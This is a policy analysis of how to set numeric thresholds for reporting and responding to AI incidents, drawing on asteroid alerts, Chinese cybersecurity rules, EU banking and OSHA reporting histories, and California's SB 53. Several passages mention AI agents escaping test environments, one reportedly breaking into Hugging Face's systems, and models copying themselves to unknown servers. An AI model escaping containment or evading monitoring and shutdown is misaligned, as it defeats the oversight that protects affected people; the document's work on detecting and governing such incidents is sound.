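A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January its chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032 had passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its notification on January 29, 2025. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on February 18, fell to about 0.3% within three days, and reached 0.004% by February 24.

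The probability was calculated correctly both when it rose and when it collapsed. Early observations fix an orbit only roughly, leaving a long strip of possible positions for the asteroid on the day of the encounter. The probability of impact is roughly the share of that strip that Earth covers. If the strip is 1.2 million kilometres long and Earth covers 12,000 kilometres of it, the chance is 1%. If better observations halve the strip and Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles to 2%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Eventually the strip no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. The notification was therefore a false alarm only in a limited sense. If astronomers' probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 alerts issued at 1% should come to nothing, and responding to this one mostly used telescope time.

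A rule of this kind would suit AI well if the probability were known, but nobody can calculate an escaped agent's chance of causing a catastrophe the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's chance of impact. A 1% threshold would therefore mostly reflect the estimator's outlook. The tiered design is easier to borrow. It calls for minor steps such as notification when evidence is weak and more disruptive ones when it is stronger, and it keeps both separate from the grade that the public sees.

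### Grades for AI incidents

The existing AI scales mostly serve research. The AI Incident Tracker, run by a group at MIT, rates events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, it scores each incident on 13 kinds of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, using five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". A language model assigns the grades, and it agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. This makes it feasible to grade a large archive, though two experts may not agree very closely.

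The tracker grades each incident separately on 13 types of harm, so nobody has to decide whether a severe financial loss outweighs a moderate injury. But "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a harmless event and a poorly documented one can get the same grade. The escape of OpenAI's test agents into Hugging Face's systems would presumably score low on most of the 13, because the scale rates harm rather than danger.

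None of these grades triggers any action. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling. Any shared scale would also need incident reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

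### China's graded reporting rules

China has gone furthest in attaching duties to numeric grades, though its rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued its incident reporting measures in September 2025, and they took effect on November 1. The measures sort incidents into four grades, and network operators must report the top three. An incident reaches a grade if it meets any one of several criteria, such as the length of an outage at critical infrastructure, the number of people whose personal data leaked, or direct economic loss.

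| Grade | People whose data leaked | Direct loss | Loss threshold divided by data threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 100 million | 100 million yuan (about $14 million) | 1 yuan a person |
| Major | 10 million | 20 million yuan | 2 yuan a person |
| Relatively large | 1 million | 5 million yuan | 5 yuan a person |
| General | Below these levels | Below these levels | |

Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, central government bodies two hours, and most other operators four. The incident's grade determines whether they must report it at all and how quickly the report is passed up. For the top two grades, the authority that receives the report must alert national officials within 30 minutes or an hour. These deadlines are far shorter than California's 15 days, and the money thresholds are far lower than $1 billion. Such speed is possible because an operator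 can check hours of outage and numbers of records in its own systems. Establishing economic loss within four hours is less plausible.

A break-in by an AI agent would count if it reached one of these levels, but the duty would normally fall on the operator of the damaged network, who may not know that an AI was responsible. The rules cover damage to networks, systems and data, so they would not apply to a chatbot that drove its users to despair.

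China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The listing includes no numeric threshold. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives more detailed guidance. Its September 2025 guide for generative AI services sorts security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and sets out responses from prevention through to recovery. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix of principles for grading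 risks, rather than incidents that have already happened.

### An American proposal for a hazard scale

The same distinction applies to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for a "common hazard scale". The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. Its levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require safeguards, which federal examiners stationed inside the companies would check.

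The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both grade a facility by what could go wrong there. A laboratory that handles Ebola virus works at the highest biosafety level whether or not anything leaks. The proposed scale would likewise grade AI models and their safeguards, so it resembles the capability thresholds in company policies more than INES. An official could not use it to rate how serious a break-in was. The two kinds of scale could still support each other, because the agencies would have to test the levels against real incidents. A serious event caused by a model in a low category would be good evidence that the category was wrong.

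### Deaths, money, distress and loss of control

Any scale that combines different harms into a single grade implicitly equates amounts of those harms. SB 53 treats 50 people killed or seriously injured as equivalent to $1 billion in property damage, or $20 million a victim. For deaths, that is fairly close to the US Department of Transportation's 2024 figure of about $13.7 million per prevented death. But the statute also counts a serious injury as equal to a death, which few people would accept as a general principle. In the Chinese rules, the implied value of one person's leaked data falls from five yuan to one as the grade rises, probably because officials chose round numbers for each column separately.

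One remedy is to convert everything into a common unit. Wheatley and his co-authors used dollars and put a price on lives lost. Health economists often use years of healthy life instead, which lets them include psychological harm. The Global Burden of Disease study gives a year of moderate depression a weight of 0.396, where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. If 50 people die with 40 years of life ahead of each of them, the loss is 2,000 years. About 5,050 people with moderate depression for a year would together lose as much. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly cause that much harm without any deaths, and no American incident rule would cover it. The difficulty is showing that the chatbot caused the depression, and persuading people that 5,050 recoverable illnesses are as bad as 50 deaths.

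Some harms cannot be converted to numbers. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) favour numbers for cyberattacks, where there is long experience and existing reporting. They consider damage to fundamental rights or to the information environment inherently qualitative, and loss of control very hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Where numbers don't work, they suggest grading by scenario, with experts describing a full disaster as the top tier and its partial stages as lower ones. Their tiers apply to AI systems, but the method would also work for events.

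Incidents with the same grade may also need different responses. The World Internet Conference report recommends quick containment for fast-spreading harms, long-term monitoring for slowly accumulating ones, and safeguards before deployment for harms that may be irreversible. A $1 billion theft and an AI agent at large might deserve the same grade, but only the second might still be getting worse. This is a reason to attach duties to the separate columns, as the MIT tracker's design would allow, and to keep the single overall grade for informing the public.

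For loss of control, the defence-in-depth criterion in INES looks like the best starting point, because it grades an event by how many safeguards were left and needs no estimate of the harm that might have followed. An AI version could grade an incident by whether the test environment contained the agent, whether monitoring caught it, and whether staff could still shut it down. However, AI developers have no agreed list of safeguards like the one nuclear engineers have for reactors. The cap at Level 3 would also have to be removed, because a model that has copied itself to unknown servers may go on to do more damage, unlike a reactor that came close to disaster and is now safely shut down.

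## Setting the level: false alarms, missed events and past data

After lawmakers decide what to count, they have to choose a number. A sensible choice depends on how harmful a needless response would be compared with a missed event, and on how often real incidents would reach each possible level. Comparing the harms takes only a little arithmetic, but estimating the frequencies requires records of past incidents, which bank and workplace regulators have and AI regulators mostly don't.

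### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies precautions. Suppose that acting costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, and that without action the loss has probability *p*. Doing nothing then costs *pL* on average, so acting is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

A fruit grower who can spend $1,000 on heaters to save a $20,000 crop should light them whenever the chance of a killing frost is above 5%.

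Suppose that suspending an AI model would cost $20 million in lost business and would prevent a $2 billion loss. The cut-off probability is $20 million divided by $2 billion, or 1%. If the chance of the loss is 3%, waiting costs $60 million on average, so the authority should suspend the model. If the chance is 0.5%, waiting costs $10 million on average and is the better choice.

A report costs far less than a suspension, say $50,000 of engineers', lawyers' and officials' time. If the report were certain to prevent the $2 billion loss, the cut-off would be 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. But a report only prevents a loss if somebody acts on it. If one report in ten led to action that prevented the loss, the average benefit would be $200 million and the cut-off would be one in 4,000, leaving aside the cost of that action. That is still one-fortieth of the cut-off for a suspension.

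| Response | Cost | Loss prevented, on average | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model that hospitals and banks depend on | $400 million | $2 billion | 20% |
| Suspend an ordinary model | $20 million | $2 billion | 1% |
| Report, with a one-in-ten chance of preventing the loss | $50,000 | $200 million | 0.025% |
| Report, certain to prevent the loss | $50,000 | $2 billion | 0.0025% |

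The main reason to set a reporting trigger far below an intervention trigger is that, if a law used the same number for both, regulators would either suspend models on weak evidence or receive reports only when an emergency was already obvious.

*L* includes only the loss that is still avoidable. If 51 people have died in an accident that is over, their deaths matter to this calculation only as evidence of what might happen next. An agent that has injured nobody but is still spreading could justify a much more expensive response. SB 53's threshold of 50 victims is based on past harm, so it is a poor guide to when an authority should step in, though it may be a useful trigger for an investigation.

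The rule also shows why a developer using its own judgement would set the level too high. Suppose a report would cost the developer $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and the developer would bear only $200 million of the $2 billion loss. If the report has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the loss, it is worth $20 million to the developer. Reporting then pays only if the probability is above 25%, which is a thousand times the 0.025% threshold that is best for the public.

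### Choosing a point on the curve

AI laws set thresholds in quantities that someone can observe, not in probabilities, but past cases can be used to estimate how likely an emergency is at a given threshold. In an invented example, an authority has records of 1,000 incidents in which an AI agent tried to leave its test environment, ten of which went on to need an emergency response. The authority tries out several thresholds for the number of outside computers the agent reached.

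| Respond when the agent reaches at least | Serious cases caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 computer | 10 | 400 |
| 10 computers | 9 | 100 |
| 100 computers | 6 | 15 |
| 1,000 computers | 2 | 1 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of serious cases caught against the share of other cases that trigger false alarms. Each threshold is one point on the curve, and a lower threshold catches more serious cases but causes more false alarms. No threshold on this curve catches all ten serious cases without hundreds of false alarms. The WHO notification questions show the same trade-off in practice, since they flagged nearly every disease event of concern but also most of the others.

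An authority can use the cost-loss rule to choose the threshold. Lowering it from 100 computers to 10 adds 88 responses, three of them needed. If each response is a suspension costing $20 million, and each needed one prevents a $2 billion loss, the added responses cost $1.76 billion and prevent $6 billion in losses, so the change is worthwhile. Lowering the threshold again to 1 computer adds 301 responses, only one of them needed. The authority would spend about $6 billion to prevent a $2 billion loss. Of these four levels, 10 computers is therefore the best for a suspension.

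The trigger for reports, by contrast, should be set at a single computer. The same 301 extra reports would cost about $15 million, while catching the one extra serious case would be worth $200 million on average, even if only one report in ten leads to prevention.

Most alarms would be false even at the best threshold, which is 10 computers. At that level, the authority would suspend a model 109 times and be right nine times, so 92% of the alarms would be false. The threshold would still be the right one, because one alarm in 12 would be a serious case, well above the 1% cut-off. When disasters are rare, a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a threshold is too low.

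A better trigger variable improves the whole curve of false alarms against missed events, which changing the threshold can't do. If the authority also knew whether the agent had obtained passwords, it might catch nine serious cases with 30 false alarms instead of 100.

### How often a threshold would fire

Disaster losses usually have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose that 1,000 AI incidents a year each cause more than $100,000 in damage, and that losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Then 100 incidents a year exceed $1 million, ten exceed $10 million and one exceeds $100 million, while an incident crosses a $1 billion threshold once every ten years on average.

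More generally, the yearly number of incidents above a size *x* is

*N*(*x*) = 1,000 × ($100,000 / *x*)^α,

where the exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare. The example above uses α = 1. Small changes in α have enormous effects, because the step from $100,000 to $1 billion is a factor of 10,000.

| Exponent α | Incidents a year above $10 million | Incidents a year above $1 billion |
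|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (the estimate for nuclear accident costs) | About 79 | About 6 |
| 1 | 10 | One in 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1 | One in 1,000 years |

An agency can also use the formula to calculate the threshold from the number of reports it wants. If it wants about 20 a year to learn from, and α is 1, it should set the threshold at $5 million, so a threshold of $1 billion is 200 times too high for that purpose.

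Waiting is a slow way to learn how often a high threshold will be crossed. If it is crossed once every ten years on average, there is about a 61% chance of no crossings in the first five years. A first year without a crossing would not rule out a rate as high as three a year, because at that rate about one year in 20 would have no crossings by chance.

Researchers can't determine the exponent from existing AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database has few entries that plainly involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it is debatable whether the largest ones count as AI incidents. One entry covers the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Unlike a frontier model, that software followed fixed rules. Including or excluding the two crashes changes the record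 of large AI disasters more than the choice of statistical method does. Many other entries give no dollar figure.

The database also relies heavily on press coverage, which favours large and dramatic events. In the earlier example, 1,000 incidents exceed $100,000 and ten of those exceed $10 million. If journalists report all ten of the largest but only 1% of the rest, the database will contain about 20 incidents above $100,000, and half of them will exceed $10 million, compared with a true share of 1%. Anyone who extended that pattern to larger losses would predict five incidents a year above $1 billion, 50 times the true rate.

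There is also an opposite bias, because serious incidents inside AI companies may never reach the press, and people may never trace a theft or a death to a model. The two biases don't cancel out in any predictable way.

The rate is also changing. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Part of that increase probably reflects greater attention rather than more harm. But if real incidents kept growing that fast and the distribution of their sizes stayed the same, a threshold now crossed once in ten years would be crossed almost once a year after five years.

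### Payment incidents

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, set a threshold for reporting incidents and changed it after collecting reports. Its guidelines under the EU's payment services directive (PSD2) have required banks and other payment companies to report major incidents since January 2018. For its first review, the EBA assessed more than 6,000 reports from 2018 and 2019 (*Final Report Revised Guidelines on major incident reporting under PSD2*, 2021).

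The review found both false alarms and missed events. According to the EBA's *Consultation Paper on the revision of the Guidelines on major incident reporting* (2020), about 95% of the reported incidents were operational failures, many of them brief glitches with little effect on anyone. Only 5% were security incidents, and some important security incidents seemed to meet too few of the criteria to be reportable.

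A company had to report an incident that met one criterion at a "higher impact" level or three at a "lower impact" level. An incident met one of the higher-level criteria if it affected more than €5 million in transactions. The EBA tested three replacements against the reports it held.

| New threshold | Fall in reports triggered only by this criterion | The EBA's view |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | 21% | Reduces reports too little |
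| €15 million | 30% | Preferred |
| €20 million | 47% | Might miss significant incidents |

This is close to the method described above, and few AI rules could copy it today. However, the published reasoning is incomplete because the percentages show how many reports each threshold would remove, but not how many of those reports described serious incidents. A 47% fall would be excellent if all the lost reports were trivial. The EBA had the reports and could have counted the serious ones, but its cost-benefit analysis doesn't include that figure.

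Moving the threshold would also have had less effect than those percentages suggest. Each of the three options would have cut total reports by only 2% to 4%, because most incidents met several criteria and would have been reportable anyway. The European Banking Federation complained in its *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines* that the change would do little for large banks, where even a short outage can affect €15 million in payments, and suggested a threshold of €25 million.

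The EBA added a criterion to catch the missed security incidents. Changing the €5 million threshold would not have helped much, because a break-in may not interrupt any payments. In the final version, the new criterion covers malicious actions that compromise payment systems, and the EBA expected the whole package of changes to reduce reportable incidents by more than 10% (EBA, 2021). The directive requires a review at least every two years. California's review is yearly but doesn't cover the 50-victim and $1 billion figures.

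The 6,000 reports gave the EBA an incomplete picture. It found that some companies didn't know the guidelines or didn't report as required, according to IR Global's *Improving major incident reporting for payment services*.

### The thresholds in DORA

On January 17, 2025, the reporting rules of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaced the payment guidelines, according to the EBA's *Guidelines on major incidents reporting under PSD2*. DORA covers 20 types of financial company. Its numeric thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which builds on the payment guidelines so that companies wouldn't have to start again.

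An incident must first affect critical services, meaning that it affects systems that support the company's critical or important functions, affects financial services that need authorisation or supervision, or involves a successful and malicious break-in. The company must then check six criteria.

| Criterion | Met if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; any client or counterpart important to the company's business or to the market |
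| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; likely loss of clients, with a material effect on the business |
| Duration | Incident longer than 24 hours; downtime longer than 2 hours for systems that support critical functions |
| Geography | Impact in two or more EU member states |
| Data | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the business or its compliance with regulations; a malicious break-in that may lead to data losses |
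| Cost | Costs and losses above €100,000, or likely to exceed it |

An incident is "major", and therefore reportable, if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the six criteria. A malicious break-in that may lead to data losses needs no second criterion. Smaller incidents with a shared cause can also count together.

Suppose a bank's payment app fails for three hours and 6,000 of its 50,000 customers can't pay. The outage is longer than two hours and affects 12% of customers, so the bank must report it. At a bank with 5 million app customers, the same 6,000 would be 0.12%, and the outage would meet only the duration criterion. If 120,000 of that bank's customers were affected, it would have to report the outage, although that is only 2.4%. The Commission added the absolute figure of 100,000 mainly for large companies, where a small percentage can be many people.

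Requiring two criteria reduces false alarms. Many outages last two hours and many problems get into the press, but an incident that does both is more likely to matter. The rule also works with incomplete data, so an authority doesn't have to wait for a final count. A company that doesn't know how many clients an incident affected must estimate the number from comparable periods, and it must also estimate any costs it can't yet determine.

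Copying DORA's cost criterion directly into an AI rule would be a mistake, although Gomez and colleagues praise DORA's thresholds as measurable and graduated. The criterion counts the reporting company's costs and losses, such as overtime, legal advice, compensation and lost revenue. That works for a bank whose own systems fail, but when an AI agent breaks into another company, most of the damage falls on the victim, and the developer's costs could stay below the €100,000 threshold. DORA's exception for break-ins also has a gap, because it covers only "malicious" access. The drafters probably never considered whether an agent that escapes during a test acts maliciously when no person intended an attack.

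### From three hospitalisations to one

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), by contrast, has repeatedly lowered the number of injured workers that triggers a report. Employers have had to report every work-related death since 1971.

| Rule from | Injuries that an employer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Five or more workers hospitalised | 48 hours |
| 1994 | Three or more workers hospitalised | 8 hours |
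| 2015 | One worker hospitalised, an amputation or the loss of an eye | 24 hours |

The threshold of three hospitalisations had almost stopped producing reports. Employers nationwide reported 14 multiple hospitalisations in fiscal year 2010, according to OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements* (2014). Tens of thousands of workers went to hospital that year, but rarely three from the same incident.

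OSHA then had to predict how many reports a threshold of one would produce, and its estimates ranged from 25,000 to about 112,000 a year. The highest came from a study of hospital records, which had estimated that workers' compensation insurance paid for 210,000 admissions a year, about 53% of them unplanned. Scaling up records from Massachusetts gave 96,000, and applying the study's percentages to official injury statistics for 2009 gave 66,000. The lowest came from scaling up the reports received by six states that already required employers to report single hospitalisations. OSHA suspected that employers in those states weren't reporting everything. It chose the highest estimate, added 5,000 amputations treated without a hospital stay, and based its costs on 117,000 reports a year, assuming that every employer would comply.

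Business groups predicted that the reports would overwhelm OSHA. A tree care association asked how the agency would cope when calls rose from 4,600 to 210,000 a year. OSHA replied that it did not intend to inspect every workplace that reported, and that the six states had managed.

*Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016), written by the agency's head at the time, records that employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in 2015, including 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations. The count excludes states that run their own safety programmes, and OSHA's *Severe Injury Report* estimates that reports of this kind cover about half of American workers. If the other half reported at the same rate, the national total would be roughly 21,000, including about 15,000 hospitalisations. The forecast based on actual reports was much closer than the one based on hospital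 records. This suggests that an AI regulator should budget for the number of reports developers are likely to send, and treat the gap between that number and the number of real incidents as a separate problem.

Michaels believed that employers failed to report perhaps half or more of severe injuries to OSHA, partly because small companies didn't know about the rule and partly because others thought they would lose little by staying silent. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance* (2018) cites a Massachusetts check of employer reports against workers' compensation claims. The check covered 120 of the most serious amputations, and employers had reported 38 of them. Lowering a threshold doesn't produce complete data unless regulators can compare the reports with an independent record, and AI regulators have nothing like workers' compensation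 claims.

Even so, the new threshold revealed hazards that the old one would have hidden. Soon after the change, OSHA's Atlanta office noticed many reports of workers losing fingertips in food slicers at supermarkets and restaurants, and sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. No number of these accidents would have triggered the earlier rule, because a food slicer almost never puts three people in hospital at once.

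Michaels reports that OSHA inspected about a third of the workplaces and, for 62% of reports, asked employers to investigate for themselves and propose a remedy. This kept the work manageable, but the Inspector General estimated that in 87% of employer investigations, OSHA either hadn't justified leaving the matter to the employer or had closed the case without enough evidence that the hazard was gone. An agency that lowers its threshold needs a way to follow up on reports with little effort, and a way to check that the follow-up works.

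### Too little history

The usual objection to applying these methods to AI is a lack of data. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises an expert discussion organised by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, reports that numeric risk limits like those in aviation are difficult to set for frontier AI because the systems are new, change constantly and have many uses, and there are few past incidents to learn from. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 166 experts, found no consensus on how to justify specific thresholds and general agreement that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. Both sources mainly concern limits on what models can do or how risky they may be, but the shortage of data affects incident thresholds too.

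Some participants in the discussion replied, correctly, that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed its thresholds. This is not very reassuring, because nobody can yet divide an AI agent into parts with known failure rates. Nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves separately and combine their failure rates into an estimate for a whole reactor.

The cost-loss rule provides a stronger reply. If experts disagree about whether an escaped agent has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of causing a $2 billion loss, they should all still want a report, because both figures are above the 0.025% cut-off for one. Their disagreement does matter for a suspension, because the 1% cut-off lies between their estimates. The lack of history is therefore a good argument against an automatic shutdown at a fixed number, but a weak one against a low reporting trigger.

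A low reporting trigger also supplies the missing data, and a trigger set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. Officials soon notice when reports describe trivial glitches, as the EBA did in its first review, but when the level is too high, few reports arrive and nothing prompts a review. OSHA took 23 years to lower its threshold from five hospitalisations to three, and another 21 to lower it to one.

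More reports don't guarantee a good estimate of the worst cases. Small incidents can be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe only if both have similar causes. A group of safety professionals who opposed OSHA's change cited a RAND study which, they said, had found that workplaces with a death usually posed less risk of serious injury afterwards. They also asked for evidence that reports had made workplaces safer. OSHA couldn't say what the 1971 and 1994 rules had achieved, because it hadn't set up a way to measure their effects when it introduced them. An AI agency could avoid that problem by recording from the first year which kinds of small incident come before larger ones.

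## Is the number arbitrary, and does that matter?

Past incidents and estimates of cost can narrow a threshold to a range, but they rarely point to one exact number. Data that favour a threshold of 10 over one of 100 won't favour 10 over 11. Critics can therefore call any exact threshold arbitrary, and their argument is short:

1. Nothing relevant separates an incident with 50 casualties from one with 51.
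2. The law should treat like cases alike.
3. So a law that requires a report of the second incident but not of the first is unjustified.

### Fifty victims and fifty-one

The first premise is nearly true. The fifty-first victim matters as much as any other, but an official would learn much the same from an incident with 50 victims as from one with 51, and would probably want the same response to both. The harm differs by 2%, yet the law requires a full report of the larger incident and nothing for the smaller one.

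But the premise applies equally to 51 and 52, and to every other pair of neighbouring numbers. Anyone who accepted it at each step would have to treat one death and 10,000 deaths alike. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking nearly all of them does, because the small differences add up. The premise shows that no exact number is special, but it does not show that the law should do without one.

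Sometimes a legislature can avoid a sharp line by making the consequence grow with the harm. A fine of $100,000 per victim rises by only 2% between 50 victims and 51. A company either files a report or doesn't, but lawmakers could still make the step smaller by asking for a one-page notice after a single death and a full investigation after 50. For harm from a catastrophic risk, the American laws have one large step instead, so the objection to sharp lines is a fair criticism of their design.

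A numeric threshold treats similar cases differently at one known point on the scale. Whether that counts against using a number depends on the alternative. Without a number, somebody has to judge each case, and people may judge identical cases differently, as the national health offices did with WHO's notification questions. Such differences can occur anywhere on the scale.

Whether two cases are alike also depends on the purpose of comparing them. If a report is meant to help authorities learn, an incident with five deaths may be as useful as one with 51. A threshold of 50 then wrongly excludes every incident with between one and 50 deaths. This complaint is much more serious than the one about neighbouring numbers, because moving the threshold to 49 or 52 would not answer it.

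### Lines that someone has to draw

The best-known judicial reply to the charge of arbitrariness is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of a mortgage only if the loan ran for more than five years, and the US Supreme Court struck the tax down as unequal treatment. Holmes argued that the law must separate night from day and childhood from maturity, although no logical method can fix the exact point. The point looks arbitrary by itself, but once a judge accepts that there has to be one, the legislature's choice should stand unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

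The Supreme Court quoted this passage with approval in 1974, in *Village of Belle Terre v. Boraas*, when it upheld a village's rule that no more than two unrelated people could share a house. The residents had asked why two were acceptable and three were not. The Court answered that every line a legislature draws leaves out some cases it could have included.

Holmes was telling judges when to leave a law alone, and that is a low standard for the people who write the law. Knowing that a court would probably accept 5, 50 or 500 doesn't help a legislator choose between them.

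In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule considers agencies that face genuine uncertainty, meaning that they can't attach probabilities to the outcomes. Such an agency may have no reason to prefer one option to another (a first-order reason) but a good reason to settle on something (a second-order reason), because having no rule would be worse. Even a coin toss can then be rational, and Vermeule thinks courts should accept the result. They may still check that the agency first made a reasonable effort to gather information, although the value of more research can be uncertain too.

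This excuses an arbitrary choice between 50 and 60 victims, because no available evidence favours either and companies need to know which applies. The choice between 50 and 5 still needs a justification, because a lower threshold would bring in more incidents to learn from and create more work for developers and officials. Arbitrariness matters when the number could have been ten times smaller and nobody has to explain why it isn't.

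### When a rule beats judgement

Lawyers call a precise command a rule ("drive no faster than 55 miles an hour") and a general one a standard ("drive at a reasonable speed"). In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an official works out what a standard requires afterwards.

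A rule therefore costs more to write, and a standard costs more each time somebody has to apply it. In a simplified form, if a rule costs *D* more to develop and saves *s* per case, it is the cheaper choice when the number of cases *n* satisfies

*n* × *s* > *D*.

Suppose finding the right threshold costs $6 million in research, and a clear threshold saves $60,000 of lawyers' and officials' time per case. The threshold would pay for itself after 100 cases. AI agents could quickly make 100 attempts to leave a test environment, but there may never be 100 disasters with more than 50 victims.

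On this reasoning, precise rules suit frequent events and standards suit rare ones. The American AI laws do nearly the reverse. They set an exact number for catastrophes but don't define "loss of control", which is likely to be more common.

But large developers also use the definition of catastrophic risk in their published safety frameworks and in the summaries they send to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, so it is used far more often than disasters occur. Kaplow also warns against confusing precision with simplicity. A precise rule can have many parts, like the EU's six criteria for incidents at financial companies, so it need not be as crude as a single number.

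The case for standards is good here. An official asked whether the break-in at Hugging Face was a serious loss of control would probably say yes, whereas a count of victims gives zero. AI incidents are new and varied, so any list or number will miss some that matter. The number also doesn't make SB 53 precise, because a developer that has counted 60 victims must still apply standards to decide whether its model "materially" contributed and whether there was "meaningful" human oversight. Standards become more definite with use, and Holmes himself allowed for a line "gradually picked out by successive decisions". They also need amending less often, because officials can apply the same words to new technology.

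Two features of AI reporting weaken this case. First, the developer is the first to apply the standard, and it has reasons to find that an incident wasn't serious. A vague duty makes that finding easy to defend. If the law instead requires a report for more than 50 deaths, a company that hides the fifty-first has plainly broken it. Second, successive decisions clarify a standard only if people can read them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries are anonymized and aggregated, so developers would see little of how officials had judged earlier cases. To make a standard clearer over time, an agency would have to publish its reasoning, perhaps without company names.

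American gas pipeline regulations combine numeric thresholds with a general clause. An operator must report a release of gas that causes a death, a hospital stay or property damage above a stated figure. It must also report any event that is "significant in the judgment of the operator", even if the event meets none of those criteria. The numbers set a minimum that nobody can dispute, and the general clause covers events the drafters didn't foresee. A similar clause in an AI law would be weak if only the developer applied it, but it would stop a developer from using the number as a complete defence.

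### Where 50 and $1 billion came from

SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, specified $500 million in damage but referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The next year's bills replaced that phrase with a count.

| Date | Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| June 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
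| July 2025 | SB 53, draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| September 2025 | SB 53, final | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315; the federal FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

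Halving the required number of victims broadened SB 53, but another change narrowed it. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, only "a single incident" remained. The July wording would probably have covered a thousand small thefts by one model as a single scheme, but the final text may not cover them. For harms that build up across many victims, this change may matter more than the lower threshold.

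There is little public explanation for the threshold of 50 victims. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, for example by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't include the change from 100 victims to 50, which widened the bill. The committee did explain why the definition names certain kinds of conduct. It relied on advice from the governor's expert working group to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. That is a reason to list weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 50 victims.

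The thresholds most likely came from bargaining. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer on AI, describes them as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. Compromise is a reason of sorts for choosing a number, and passing any law may require it, but these numbers reflect the strength of the two sides in September 2025 rather than evidence about incidents.

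Other lawmakers then adopted the same wording in a second Illinois bill, SB 3261, and in the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that current American bills all set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion. Copying a number adds no evidence for it, though so many matching texts can look like a consensus of experts.

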